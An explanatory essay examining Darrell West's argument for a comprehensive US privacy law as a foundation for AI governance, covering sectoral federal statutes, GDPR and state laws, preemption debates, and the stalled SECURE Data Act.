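# Darrell West's case for a US national privacy law as a basis for governing AI

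## Darrell West and the gap in US privacy law

The United States has no single law on how companies may collect, use and sell information about people. Congress has written separate laws for particular industries and kinds of data, and since 2018 nearly half of the states have added broader laws of their own. Darrell M. West, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, argues that Congress should pass a comprehensive privacy law, which would set rules for personal data across most of the economy. He thinks the spread of artificial intelligence makes the lack of such a law more harmful. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) serve as models in the debate.

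West earned his doctorate at Indiana University in 1981. He had taught at Brown University for more than twenty years when Brookings announced that he would lead its Governance Studies program. He took up that post in 2008 and no longer holds it. His current Brookings profile, *Darrell M. West*, lists him as a senior fellow in its Center for Technology Innovation. His books include *Digital Government* (2005) and, with John R. Allen, *Turning Point* (2020), on policymaking for AI. As of September 2026, he hosts the TechTank podcast with Nicol Turner Lee, the center's director. The two discussed the year ahead on the podcast in Brookings' *Tech outlooks for 2026* (2026).

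### Federal law, sector by sector

Lawyers call the American approach to privacy law "sectoral" because it consists of several laws for different industries, with no overall framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Data Privacy in the 119th Congress* (2026) still described it that way in July 2026. The table lists the main federal statutes, all but the last of which appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025).

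| Law | Who must comply | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | Health care providers, health plans, clearinghouses and their business associates | Patient's consent before disclosing health information, with exceptions; notice after a breach |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Financial institutions | Notice and a chance to opt out before sharing nonpublic information with outsiders, with exceptions; security safeguards |
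| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Agencies that compile consumer reports, and firms that supply or use them | Reasonable procedures for accuracy; reports only for permitted purposes |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | Online services that target children under 13 or knowingly collect their data | Parental consent before collecting or using the data, with exceptions |
| Communications Act | Telephone, cable and satellite companies | Customer's consent before disclosing certain customer information, with exceptions |
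| Privacy Act of 1974 | Federal agencies | Limits on disclosing records about individuals; a right to see and correct one's own record |

Under most of these statutes, protection depends on who holds the data. HIPAA covers a blood pressure reading in a doctor's file, but not the same reading when the patient types it into a fitness app unconnected to a clinic or insurer.

Location data from phone apps is a common example of information that US privacy laws for specific industries don't cover. A telephone company needs a customer's consent to disclose where a call took place, but the laws for telephone companies, banks and hospitals don't apply to the maker of a weather app on the same phone. Cameron Kerry, a Brookings colleague of West's, had led the Obama administration's work on a privacy bill. In Brookings' *Filling the gaps in US data privacy laws* (2018), he wrote that most of the data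 people generate through web searches, social media, online shopping and smartphone apps lies outside any specific statute.

Much personal data ends up with data brokers, companies that collect and sell information on people they don't deal with directly. No federal sectoral law covers a broker unless its product counts as a consumer report, which can happen when buyers use it to decide whether someone qualifies for credit, insurance or a job. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule in December 2024 on when brokers meet that test but withdrew it in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Brokers do face federal limits on sending sensitive data to foreign adversaries.

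The remaining protection comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company deceives people if, for example, it breaks a promise in its own privacy policy. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC's power covers most businesses, including data brokers, but does not specify what data they may collect. The commission acts case by case, usually after the practice has occurred, and its orders bind only the companies they name. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

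### The European and Californian models

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It covers organizations in the EU, and organizations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers, notes that the GDPR, unlike most American state privacy laws, has no revenue threshold and does not exempt whole sectors.

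Under the GDPR, an organization may not use personal data (any information that relates to an identifiable person) unless it has a legal basis. The regulation lists six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a public task
- the organization's own "legitimate interests," provided the person's rights do not outweigh them

Besides having a legal basis, the organization must state its purpose and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. It may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a rule called data minimization. People can see, correct and in many cases erase the data an organization holds on them. They also have rights against automated decisions, which software makes about them wholly or largely by itself. In *Protecting Data Privacy as a Baseline for Responsible AI*, a 2024 explainer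 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Caitlin Chin-Rothmann gives job applications, credit and public benefits as examples.

Each EU country has an independent data protection authority to enforce these rules. For the most serious breaches, it can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €4 billion.

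Under California's law, by contrast, a business may generally collect and use personal data if it gives notice, and the consumer must act to stop it. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, calls this the notice-and-choice approach and finds it in nearly all the state laws. Californians can ask a business what data it holds on them, have the data corrected or deleted, and tell the business not to sell it. The state also has a dedicated regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, while enforcement elsewhere mostly falls to the state attorney general, who has many other duties. According to Salow (2026), in *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States*, California is the only state whose comprehensive law covers data on employees and business contacts.

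A Californian whose request a company ignores cannot sue the company under the CCPA. The act gives individuals a private right of action, meaning the right to sue a company for breaking the law without waiting for a regulator, only for data security violations. Most other state privacy laws have no such right, though Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, does let individuals sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Protection Law* (2019) warned that if Congress wanted to create a national right to sue, it would have to deal with the constitutional rule of standing. This rule requires a plaintiff in federal court to show a concrete injury, which can be hard when the complaint is that a company sold the plaintiff's data.

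### How many states have a law

The latest count is 23 states, which Jones (2026) reported on November 13 in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group of technology and communications firms. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont joined the list in 2026, after no state did in 2025.

Salow, a lawyer at the firm Husch Blackwell, counted 24 in June. The difference is Florida. The main duties in Florida's Digital Bill of Rights fall only on companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that also earn at least half their revenue from online advertising, run a smart speaker service or operate a very large app store. That describes a handful of firms, so IAPP leaves the law out. When it looked at seven other trackers, four did the same and three counted Florida in. (Husch Blackwell was then among the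 four.)

The count also depends on whether it includes laws that have not yet taken effect. In January 2026, JD Supra's *A New Era of Comprehensive Privacy Laws* counted 20 state laws in force, including Florida's. According to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), the four newest laws take effect later, Louisiana's and Oklahoma's on January 1, 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028. So as of December 2026, 19 or 20 laws are in force and 23 or 24 have been enacted, depending on whether Florida's is counted. For a reader who wants to know how many states have legislated for businesses in general, 23 is the best answer.

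Observers call the result a patchwork. Nearly all the laws give people rights to see and delete their data, and most let them refuse its sale, but the details differ. Some states count only an exchange for money as a "sale," while many others count an exchange for anything of value, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* explains. At least a dozen states require companies to honor a browser signal that refuses sales on every site at once. Most states tie data minimization to the purposes a company discloses in its privacy notice, which is a weak limit if the notice is broad. Maryland's rule is stricter. The trade association stresses the cost of such differences to its members, while Solove, who has no such stake, sees more similarities than differences among the laws.

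### Preemption and the federal floor

If Congress passed a national privacy law, it would have to decide what happens to state privacy laws. Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly or leave courts to infer preemption, for instance where nobody could obey both laws at once.

Congress can also set a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. Most existing privacy statutes work this way. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, for example, lets a bank share certain customer data with outsiders unless the customer objects, but it allows states to set stricter rules. California and Vermont required banks to get the customer's agreement first.

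The alternative is a single standard that replaces state laws. The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closest to this among the privacy statutes. Congress strengthened its preemption clause in 1996 to avoid conflicting state rules, but federal appeals courts have since read the clause narrowly. One court upheld a Nevada law that requires debt collectors to notify debtors and wait sixty days before reporting a medical debt.

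A federal privacy law that sets only a minimum standard can still leave disputes over how it affects state law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) overrides only "inconsistent" state laws and gives families no right to sue. Courts have disagreed on whether a family may sue under state law over the same conduct.

### One location record, from app to inference

Developers train AI models on enormous collections of text and other records, some of it about identifiable people. Users add more personal data in their prompts, since even a question to a chatbot about a rash or a divorce is information about the person asking. A model can then infer facts that nobody disclosed, and a company can use those inferences to set prices or reject applicants.

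Suppose a woman in Ohio, which has no comprehensive privacy law, lets a weather app read her location. Every few minutes the app sends out her phone's advertising identifier, its latitude and longitude, and the time, but not her name. The app's developer sells this data to a company that resells it to a broker.

The trade in location data is large. The broker Gravy Analytics obtained location data from other suppliers and claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from around a billion mobile devices, according to CyberScoop's report on an FTC complaint. The FTC said the company drew virtual boundaries around places and sold lists of people who had attended events related to medical conditions or places of worship. Biometric Update reported that one count of the complaint concerned the sale of inferences about people's health decisions, politics and religion. The final order, announced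 in January 2025, restricts what Gravy and its subsidiary Venntel may do with sensitive location data (FTC, 2025).

A company can draw a boundary around a clinic without AI, but AI lets it combine weak clues about a person. Chin-Rothmann describes how an algorithm could infer someone's income, religion or relationship status from a mix of shopping history, browsing and precise location, and how one analytics company traced months of movement in ways that could identify the owners of supposedly anonymous phones. In the Ohio woman's case, her phone's overnight location reveals her address. A model might use her regular weekday mornings at a dialysis center, along with her purchases, to label her as probably having kidney disease. The label could be wrong, and she would have no obvious way to learn that it exists.

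A buyer could then use it. Something similar has happened with driving data. CSIS reports that until March 2024 General Motors sold records of customers' trip lengths and speeds to data brokers, and the records affected what those customers paid for insurance.

HIPAA does not protect the woman in this chain, because neither the app nor the broker is a health care provider or works for one. The Fair Credit Reporting Act might protect her if an insurer or employer used the label to judge her. Otherwise she depends on the FTC to find the broker and bring a case.

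Her position would change if she moved, provided the companies were large enough to be covered by the state's law. Virginia has banned the sale of precise location data since July 2026, and Connecticut since October. In California she could tell the companies to delete her data or stop selling it, but she would have to make the request herself, because the governor vetoed a broad ban on selling such data as "a step too far," according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. From January 2027, Delaware will treat inferences that reveal sensitive characteristics as sensitive data, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*. In Vermont, from 2028, she could question a profile that kept her from getting an apartment, learn the reason for it and ask for the data to be corrected. In the European Union, the app's developer, the reseller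 and the broker would each have needed a legal basis before handling her location data.

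## West's argument for a national privacy law

West makes his case piecemeal, in short commentaries, podcast remarks and passages of longer works. The fullest version is *How AI can enable public surveillance*, his April 2025 commentary for Brookings. It is under a thousand words long and mentions a national privacy bill in two sentences. The rest explains why he thinks one would help.

### Surveillance at scale

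West starts with AI's ability to work through large sets of existing records, find patterns in people's behavior and act on them, for a great many people at once. His starkest example is China, where the authorities combine cameras, facial recognition and social media monitoring to track government critics. In the United States, according to a Politico newsletter he quotes, contractors who may be helping the Department of Homeland Security monitor social media advertise that they can scan millions of posts and have AI summarize the results.

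West gives no cost figures, but by a rough calculation, an official who spent one minute on each of a million posts would need more than eight years of full-time work. Monitoring on that scale used to take a large staff, and software removes most of that expense.

AI also needs data to analyze, and West describes the supply of personal data as "abundant and non-secured" and says that brokers buy and sell it. A month later, in Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), he gave some evidence of poor security, writing that hackers had breached leading technology companies and government agencies and that one attack in Rhode Island may have exposed the health data of hundreds of thousands of residents. He does not explain how brokers get their data, though the trade in phone location data fits his description.

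West uses workplace monitoring to illustrate the need for a national privacy law. Some American companies record their employees' keystrokes or watch their facial expressions to see who is working and who is falling behind. They can do this even when the employee is at home. West writes that without a national privacy bill, few legal safeguards limit such monitoring or require employers to disclose it, and that it is "perfectly legal" in many states.

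The last part of West's argument is political. He wrote three months into President Trump's second term, when he said "Trump loyalists" ran the major agencies and the administration was going after its critics. Some of his evidence here is weak. Sources had told Reuters that Elon Musk's team was using AI to look for hostile language in the messages of staff at the Environmental Protection Agency. West includes the agency's denial, which called the report "categorically false." The Homeland Security example is stronger, because the department confirmed that it uses digital tools to search the social media posts of people applying for visas and green cards. Unlike his points about scale, data and missing rules, this part of the argument depends on who holds office.

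West concludes that a national privacy bill could reduce some of the threats by setting standards and "blocking some of the most dangerous practices." He does not name these practices.

West's remedy fits his own examples less well than one would expect. Two of his three American cases involve federal agencies, while the state privacy laws that Congress would probably use as models regulate businesses. His third case involves employees, whom the comprehensive state laws outside California don't cover. If Congress copied one of those laws, an employer could go on logging keystrokes. A federal law could cover employees' data, as the GDPR does, but Congress would have to choose to include it. West's best example of the gap therefore supports a privacy law broader than the American norm.

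### The argument from trust

In a May 2025 commentary, West argues that new technologies spread partly because people trust them. When people don't trust a technology, they adopt it more slowly and ask the government to step in, and policymakers usually respond with new rules. He says this happened with cars, television and the internet, and he expects it to happen with AI.

West's main evidence on public opinion is a 2025 Heartland survey in which 72% of American adults said they had concerns about AI. He lists privacy intrusions among these concerns, along with cyberattacks, secrecy about how the systems work, and racial and gender bias. He adds that Republicans and Democrats differ less on technology than on most subjects, which matters for passing a bill in Congress.

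The survey figure does not show that distrust slows adoption. It counts people who have concerns, and a person can worry about a chatbot and still use it every day. West would need figures on people who avoid AI because they distrust it. The 72% also includes people who fear only biased algorithms, so it does not measure concern about privacy in particular.

He also doesn't propose a privacy law in this piece. He calls for "responsible regulation" in general and urges industry leaders to be open about what their products can and can't do. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), writing later for Brookings, draw a different conclusion from the same public distrust. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, they argue that only swift action by Congress can restore Americans' trust in AI. Their law would require a license for the most advanced models, based on audits by independent firms,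 and would focus on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. It would leave "local data privacy" to the states.

A person can accept everything West says about trust and still prefer a different law. Evidence that people trust AI more where a privacy law protects them would support a privacy law in particular, but West offers none.

### Prices that follow the shopper

In *What is dynamic pricing, and why do consumers need better protections?* (Brookings, March 2026), West describes a more everyday harm, which is that sellers can know far more than their customers. The piece opens with his memory of a bazaar in Istanbul, where he found out too late that the sellers knew the market, and him, much better than he knew them. He argues that online shopping can put every customer in that position, because a store can track what a person looks at, buys and responds to, while the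 customer knows almost nothing about how the store sets its prices.

Dynamic pricing means changing an advertised price from moment to moment. If demand for coats drops in a warm week and the price falls with it, the shopper gains, and West sees little difference from an ordinary clearance sale. He is concerned about prices that depend on who is shopping. For example, a seller could raise the price of a red shirt the moment a customer who has often bought red shirts opens the site. Consumer advocates call this "surveillance pricing" when the seller uses location or other personal details to estimate the most a person would pay. West expects AI agents, which can gather and combine such details on their own, to make the problem worse.

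This is the clearest case in his writing of a harm that depends on personal data, but he does not ask for a national privacy law in the article. He wants regulators to penalize predatory pricing, companies to disclose what data they collect and how it affects prices, and officials to have better tools for examining algorithms. He points to a Maryland bill that would ban personalized prices and make stores hold a price for at least 24 hours. He also cites a New York law, which he describes as "outlawing personalized pricing." By his account of its terms, however, the law requires retailers to post a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's data to set the price, and a store that does so may still charge the customer more.

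Whether a privacy law would better protect shoppers from personalized pricing depends on the kind of law. Most state privacy laws let a customer tell a store not to sell her data, but a store that uses its own sales records to set her price isn't selling the data. If the store's privacy notice lists pricing as a purpose, the usual state rule on data minimization would probably not stop it either. The GDPR gives her a stronger objection because it bans using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for, and she gave the store her address and purchase history to get a shirt delivered. West does not discuss the choice between these approaches.

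### What he wrote before 2025

Seven years before the surveillance commentary, West's main complaint about American data policy was nearly the opposite, that too little data was shared. West and Allen, then the president of Brookings, argued in *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (2018) that AI needs data to learn from and that companies kept almost all of it to themselves. The first of their nine recommendations was to give researchers more access to data without compromising users' privacy.

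They did say that the United States had "no uniform standards in terms of data access, data sharing, or data protection," but as part of a case for a national data strategy rather than a privacy law. They stressed the harm to innovation and research, and treated privacy as a condition on sharing data. They praised a National Cancer Institute arrangement that let certified researchers study health records with the patients' identities removed, and cited Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data as an example of what safeguards should prevent.

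Their view of the GDPR, which was to take effect the following month, was mostly critical. In a passage on ethics, they described it neutrally as a way to protect personal data and let people contest important decisions that algorithms make about them. But in their recommendations, they wrote that it placed "severe restrictions" on AI and machine learning. They argued that Europe's data rules put its own companies "at a significant disadvantage" against foreign competitors.

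West and Allen's main example was self-driving cars, which depend on very detailed maps. Companies make those maps by collecting large amounts of data on streets and movements. European governments had fined technology firms and limited what they could collect, partly because mapping cars had picked up personal information from unprotected Wi-Fi networks. West and Allen warned that fully autonomous driving would stagnate in Europe if regulators read the GDPR strictly. They preferred that governments set broad objectives for AI rather than regulate individual algorithms.

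For part of the criticism, West and Allen relied on a quotation that overstated the GDPR, describing it as prohibiting "any automated decision" that significantly affects EU citizens. The regulation restricts decisions made entirely by software, and it permits even those when a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Amazon, which had an interest in data rules, paid for the report. Brookings states that its donors do not influence its authors' conclusions, and nothing in the text shows otherwise.

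West does not admire the European model without reservation. In the 2018 report, he considered the GDPR too strict. It is unclear whether he still does, because he doesn't mention it in any of his 2025 and 2026 pieces on surveillance, the backlash and pricing. In the pricing article, he commends a different European law, the Digital Services Act, for its rules on transparency in online transactions.

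By 2020 West had moved closer to supporting a general privacy law. In an interview about *Turning Point*, which Brookings rebroadcast as *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020), he briefly named privacy as an issue that "cuts across every particular sector." When the host asked him to describe the cross-cutting problems, he talked about fairness, bias, transparency, safety and who should make the decisions, and did not return to privacy.

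West was more explicit when Andy Fitch interviewed him about the book for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. He said the country already had fairly strong privacy rules for education and health care, but not for online shopping and consumer apps. He argued that privacy "probably demands an across-the-board approach" because businesses of many kinds run into similar problems with personal data, and because "weaknesses in one sector also make the others more vulnerable." The second reason is stronger, since strict rules at the clinic do little to help the dialysis patient in Ohio once a broker can infer her illness.

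West told Fitch that lawmakers should write general rules only for problems that occur across sectors, and that some problems in health care or transportation need narrower rules. Answering questions on Reddit the same year, he suggested limiting how long anyone may store facial recognition images and requiring stores to tell people when they use the technology. He raised both ideas again in the February 2026 podcast, according to Brookings' transcript. Both are common provisions in privacy laws, and they are about as specific as he gets about what a national law should say.

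In 2023 West proposed a different institution, suggesting that it might be time for a new federal agency to regulate AI. He made the suggestion in *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), which Brookings published on May 17, the day after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. West listed loss of privacy among the harms that worried the senators, but he did not mention a privacy law as a remedy. The proposals he reviewed included disclosure, outside audits, licenses and ethics boards. He warned that without a new agency, the country would end up with a "Tower of Babel" of separate AI rules for finance, health, housing and other areas.

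West's most consistent position in these texts is his dislike of a sector-by-sector approach. It led him toward general privacy rules in 2020 and toward a general AI regulator in 2023. The two ideas are compatible but separate, and a Congress with limited time might well pass one and drop the other.

### Useful, or necessary first?

In April 2025, West said that a national privacy bill could help but "would not be a comprehensive solution." He also wrote that government agencies should be barred from using AI or facial recognition to spy on individuals or to monitor what they say publicly on social media. Treating this as a separate measure is sensible, because a law written for shops, apps and data brokers does little about an official who reads public posts. West sees such surveillance as a danger to political speech as much as to privacy.

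West repeated this position in February 2026, after his co-host, Nicol Turner Lee, explained why children would remain exposed online while the country had no data privacy law. West replied that the United States "definitely" needed one, that he and Turner Lee had both called for it, and that their colleague Cameron Kerry had written on it extensively. He said a law would address some of the problems they had discussed but would not solve all of them. The exchange took less than a minute. In September 2026 he hosted another episode, Brookings' *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, with Tom Wheeler and Bill Galston. Its published description mentions proposals on AI safety but not privacy.

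If AI makes monitoring cheap, personal data is easy to buy and few rules limit its use, then a law restricting collection and sale would make some monitoring harder. Those three premises are enough to show that a privacy law would be useful, and the location record in the first section supports them. To show that the law has to come before other rules on AI, West would need a further premise, that other rules fail or work much less well while personal data goes unregulated.

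West gives no reason why Congress should pass a privacy law before other AI rules. His 2020 remark that a weak sector endangers the others concerns how broad the law should be, not the order in which Congress should act. He did warn in February 2026 that guardrails adopted three or five years later would come too late, but he was talking about limits on state AI laws. He has also recommended an AI agency, a ban on government monitoring and enforcement against unfair pricing, without making any of them wait for a privacy law. The stronger idea that privacy protection is the baseline for responsible AI comes from the title of Caitlin Chin-Rothmann's explainer for CSIS, not from West.

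The modest version is easier to defend. To refute it, a critic would have to show that a national law would do little good or that its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. Pointing to AI harms unrelated to personal data would not be enough, because West has already conceded that they exist.

### What he leaves open

West does not say who should enforce the law. It could be the FTC, state attorneys general, a dedicated privacy regulator like California's or the AI agency he suggested in 2023. In his pricing article, he asks for better tools for "government regulators" but does not say which regulators he means.

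West also takes no position on whether individuals should be able to sue. He comes closest in the 2018 report, where he and Allen criticized Airbnb for making users waive their right to take it to court, because the waiver made it harder for people to fight discrimination. One might expect him to favor a private right of action in a privacy law for the same reason, but he does not draw that conclusion.

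West's writings support different answers to how strictly a privacy law should limit data collection. In 2018 he wanted researchers to have more data. In the 2020 interview he explained that facial recognition worked worse for people who are not white because developers had trained it mostly on white faces, and he wanted more representative data. To follow that advice, developers would have to gather more photographs of the people the system fails. A strict rule on data minimization could hinder this unless Congress made an exception for research or for testing systems for bias. West's texts on surveillance and bias can be reconciled only through details of this kind, which he has not set out.

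West's argument leaves open whether a national privacy law should preempt state laws. When he told Fitch in 2020 that the country needed to "reimagine federalism," he was thinking of cars, since a manufacturer can't build one model for Montana and another for Illinois. He did not extend the point to privacy, and by February 2026 he was worried about federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI. Neither remark shows whether he would let a weaker federal law replace California's privacy law. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round of federal privacy*, describes a Republican draft, the SECURE Data Act, that would broadly override state privacy laws. The bill would create the single national law West has asked for, but he does not say in any of these texts whether he would accept it on those terms.

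## Why Congress has not acted, and whether federal law should override the states

Since 2022, members of Congress have written three drafts of the kind of law West wants, but none has reached a vote of the full House. The main obstacles have been preemption of state laws and the right to sue.

### Two bipartisan failures

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act got furthest. Leading Democrats and Republicans on the commerce committees negotiated it, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. It would have limited companies to the data they needed to provide a product or service, plus a list of permitted uses. It would also have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and given individuals a limited right to sue. In exchange, it would have overridden part of state privacy law.

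Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and a Californian, declined to bring the bill to a vote. According to Kerry, she gave way to California leaders who objected to the preemption. He also spoke to influential California representatives who were willing to defy her if it came to a vote, so the bill might well have passed the House.

In 2024 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, revived much of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act as the American Privacy Rights Act. Some Republicans objected to its civil rights provision. McMorris Rodgers dropped the provision before a committee vote planned for June 27, and many advocacy groups then withdrew their support. Senator Ted Cruz opposed the right to sue, and word spread that Republican leaders would not take up the bill anyway. The full committee never voted on it.

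### The SECURE Data Act

House Republicans wrote the next bill without Democrats. John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the *SECURE Data Act* (2026), or H.R. 8413, on April 21. It would let people see, correct and delete the data a company holds on them, and refuse targeted advertising and the sale of their data. A company would need consent to use sensitive data, which includes precise location. It would need a parent's consent to use any data from a child aged 13 to 15.

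People could also refuse to let a company profile them for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. That right would cover only decisions made with "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention," so a lender could probably avoid it by having an employee glance at each result.

Like most state laws, the bill ties data minimization to the purposes a company discloses. It limits what companies collect but not how long they keep it. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it closest to the narrower state laws, such as those of Kentucky, Utah and Iowa. The bill would count only an exchange for money as a sale, and would not require companies to honor browser signals that opt users out of data sales on every site. The Commerce Department would have three years to study such signals.

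The bill would apply to businesses with at least $25 million in annual revenue that handle the data of more than 200,000 people a year. It would also cover those that handle the data of 100,000 people and earn a quarter of their revenue from selling it. It would exempt banks, hospitals, universities, nonprofits, government bodies and contractors that process data for government bodies, as well as data on employees and job applicants. These exemptions would exclude all three of West's American examples of AI surveillance, which involve two federal agencies and employers who log keystrokes.

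Another exemption lets companies use personal data for internal research to develop or improve a product. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called this an exemption for AI training data when he spoke to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the SECURE Data Act*. His description fits the wording, since training a model is a common way to develop a product.

The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and individuals could not sue under it. The FTC could treat a breach of the law as a violation of one of its own rules, which would let it seek a fine for a first offense. But it would first have to give the company 45 days' notice, and if the company fixed the problem in that time and promised not to repeat it, there would be no violation.

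The preemption clause forbids states to keep or enforce any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act," according to *The SECURE Data Act*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Null considers this one step short of barring states from legislating in the field at all. Because the bill mentions biometric data and civil rights, he expects it to override Illinois's biometric privacy law and state civil rights laws on the use of data.

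The clause is meant to give businesses certainty, but it could lead to years of lawsuits because courts would decide how far it reached, one state law at a time. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that California's rules on employee data might survive because the bill exempts that subject. Congress used similar words in the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, and the Supreme Court read them very broadly at first and more narrowly from 1995.

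### From the June hearing to the election

At a House subcommittee hearing on June 3, both parties considered the bill friendly to business but differed on whether that was good. The subcommittee's Republican chair, Gus Bilirakis, said that an American's protection now "depends entirely on which state they're in." Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, replied that the bill would stop Maryland from protecting its residents against the sale of their sensitive data.

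Some of the doubts came from Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get people's agreement before sharing their data. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often scrolls through online policies and clicks "yes" automatically.

The bill then stalled. A late August copy of LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists no action after its referral to committee in April. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, Quinlan (2026) reported in September that privacy experts saw almost no chance of a law that year. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP told her that few legislative days remained and that no bipartisan privacy bill had "any meaningful momentum." David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, said lawmakers ranked the economy, immigration and national security higher than privacy.

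Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. H.R. 8413 will expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it first. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, argues that the result closes the Republican path to preemption for at least two years. He also doesn't expect Democrats to write the rules alone, because President Trump keeps his veto and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

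Rijo is probably right about a bill like H.R. 8413, but his point may not hold for preemption in general. Pallone is in line to chair the House committee, according to *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026). He called the 2026 bill's preemption "sweeping," yet he helped negotiate the 2022 bill, which would also have overridden some state law. His record suggests he might accept preemption in return for stronger protections.

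Alan Butler, who runs the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), expects a wave of new bills and hearings, according to Newsroom America's *EPIC Vows to Be "Your Voice in the Room"* (2026). Congresswoman April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, already introduced one bill on December 3, the Federal Data Stewardship Act, which concerns the administration's handling of personal data (*Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections*, 2026). It addresses the government, which H.R. 8413 leaves out and which worries West most.

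### One deletion request in two states

If the dialysis patient in Ohio whose weather app sold her location lived in California, she could file a single request telling every registered data broker to delete her information. The state opened this service in January 2026, and more than 280,000 people signed up in the first few months. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), a letter opposing the bill, says the service reaches hundreds of brokers.

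Under the SECURE Data Act, the FTC would publish a searchable list of brokers with links to their instructions, and a consumer would have to contact each one. If there were 500 brokers and each request took ten minutes, she would need about 83 hours. Each broker would have 45 days to respond and could take 45 more. It could refuse if it could not confirm her identity.

A broker that got her data from another company could also keep the record if it stopped all uses except those the law exempts. A broker might argue that her location record is pseudonymous because it carries an advertising identifier instead of her name. The bill's deletion right does not apply to pseudonymous data if the company stores the identifying details separately and secures them.

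The bill would help a woman in Ohio, where no comprehensive privacy law gives her the right to have her data deleted. It would also generally require companies to get her consent before using her precise location. A Californian, however, would probably lose the state's one-step service for deleting data from brokers, because the bill would override state laws related to its provisions and the law behind that service clearly is.

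A federal law that set minimum protections and let states go further would help the woman in Ohio and let Californians keep their service. The argument for a single standard therefore has to be based on the drawbacks of letting state laws differ.

### The case for a single standard

Businesses say this cost is high. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Business Associations Welcome Federal Data Privacy Legislation* (2026), a group of trade associations argues that the patchwork of state laws confuses consumers and hurts small firms. Their best point is the one about small firms. A large retailer can pay lawyers to follow 23 laws, but a company with one part-time lawyer may struggle, especially as the laws keep changing. According to Quinlan, at least five states recently amended theirs.

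The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, adds a political argument. In *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act's Merits and Political Appeal*, Johnson (2026) writes that 21 states have already enacted similar provisions. Lawmakers of both parties have therefore accepted much of the bill. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency* notes that businesses have spent several years preparing for such rules.

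ITIF also produced the best-known estimate of the patchwork's potential cost. In January 2022 it projected that state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, or roughly $300 a year for every American. Small businesses would pay at least $200 billion of the total. ITIF assumed that all fifty states would pass their own laws, and counted the costs each law would impose on businesses in other states.

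That figure is a forecast, and it probably overstates what preemption would save. Fewer than half the states have passed comprehensive laws, and most of those laws follow one template. A company would still have to answer deletion requests under a federal law, so preemption would save it only the expense of handling different rules. Johnson's argument weakens the estimate further, because the more alike the state laws are, the less companies have to spend on handling the differences.

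### The case for a floor

California's privacy agency wants Congress to set "a floor, not a ceiling," so that states can add their own protections. It counts at least ten federal privacy statutes that allow this, and points out that California became one of the world's largest economies under such an arrangement. The agency is right about the overall pattern, although one statute on its list, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, overrides some state law.

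The stronger argument is that states can respond to new harms faster than Congress, which has yet to pass a comprehensive privacy law. California already gives extra protection to neural data (information about a person's nervous system), which the agency says the federal bill leaves out. If a preemptive law omitted something important, every state would have to wait for Congress to correct it.

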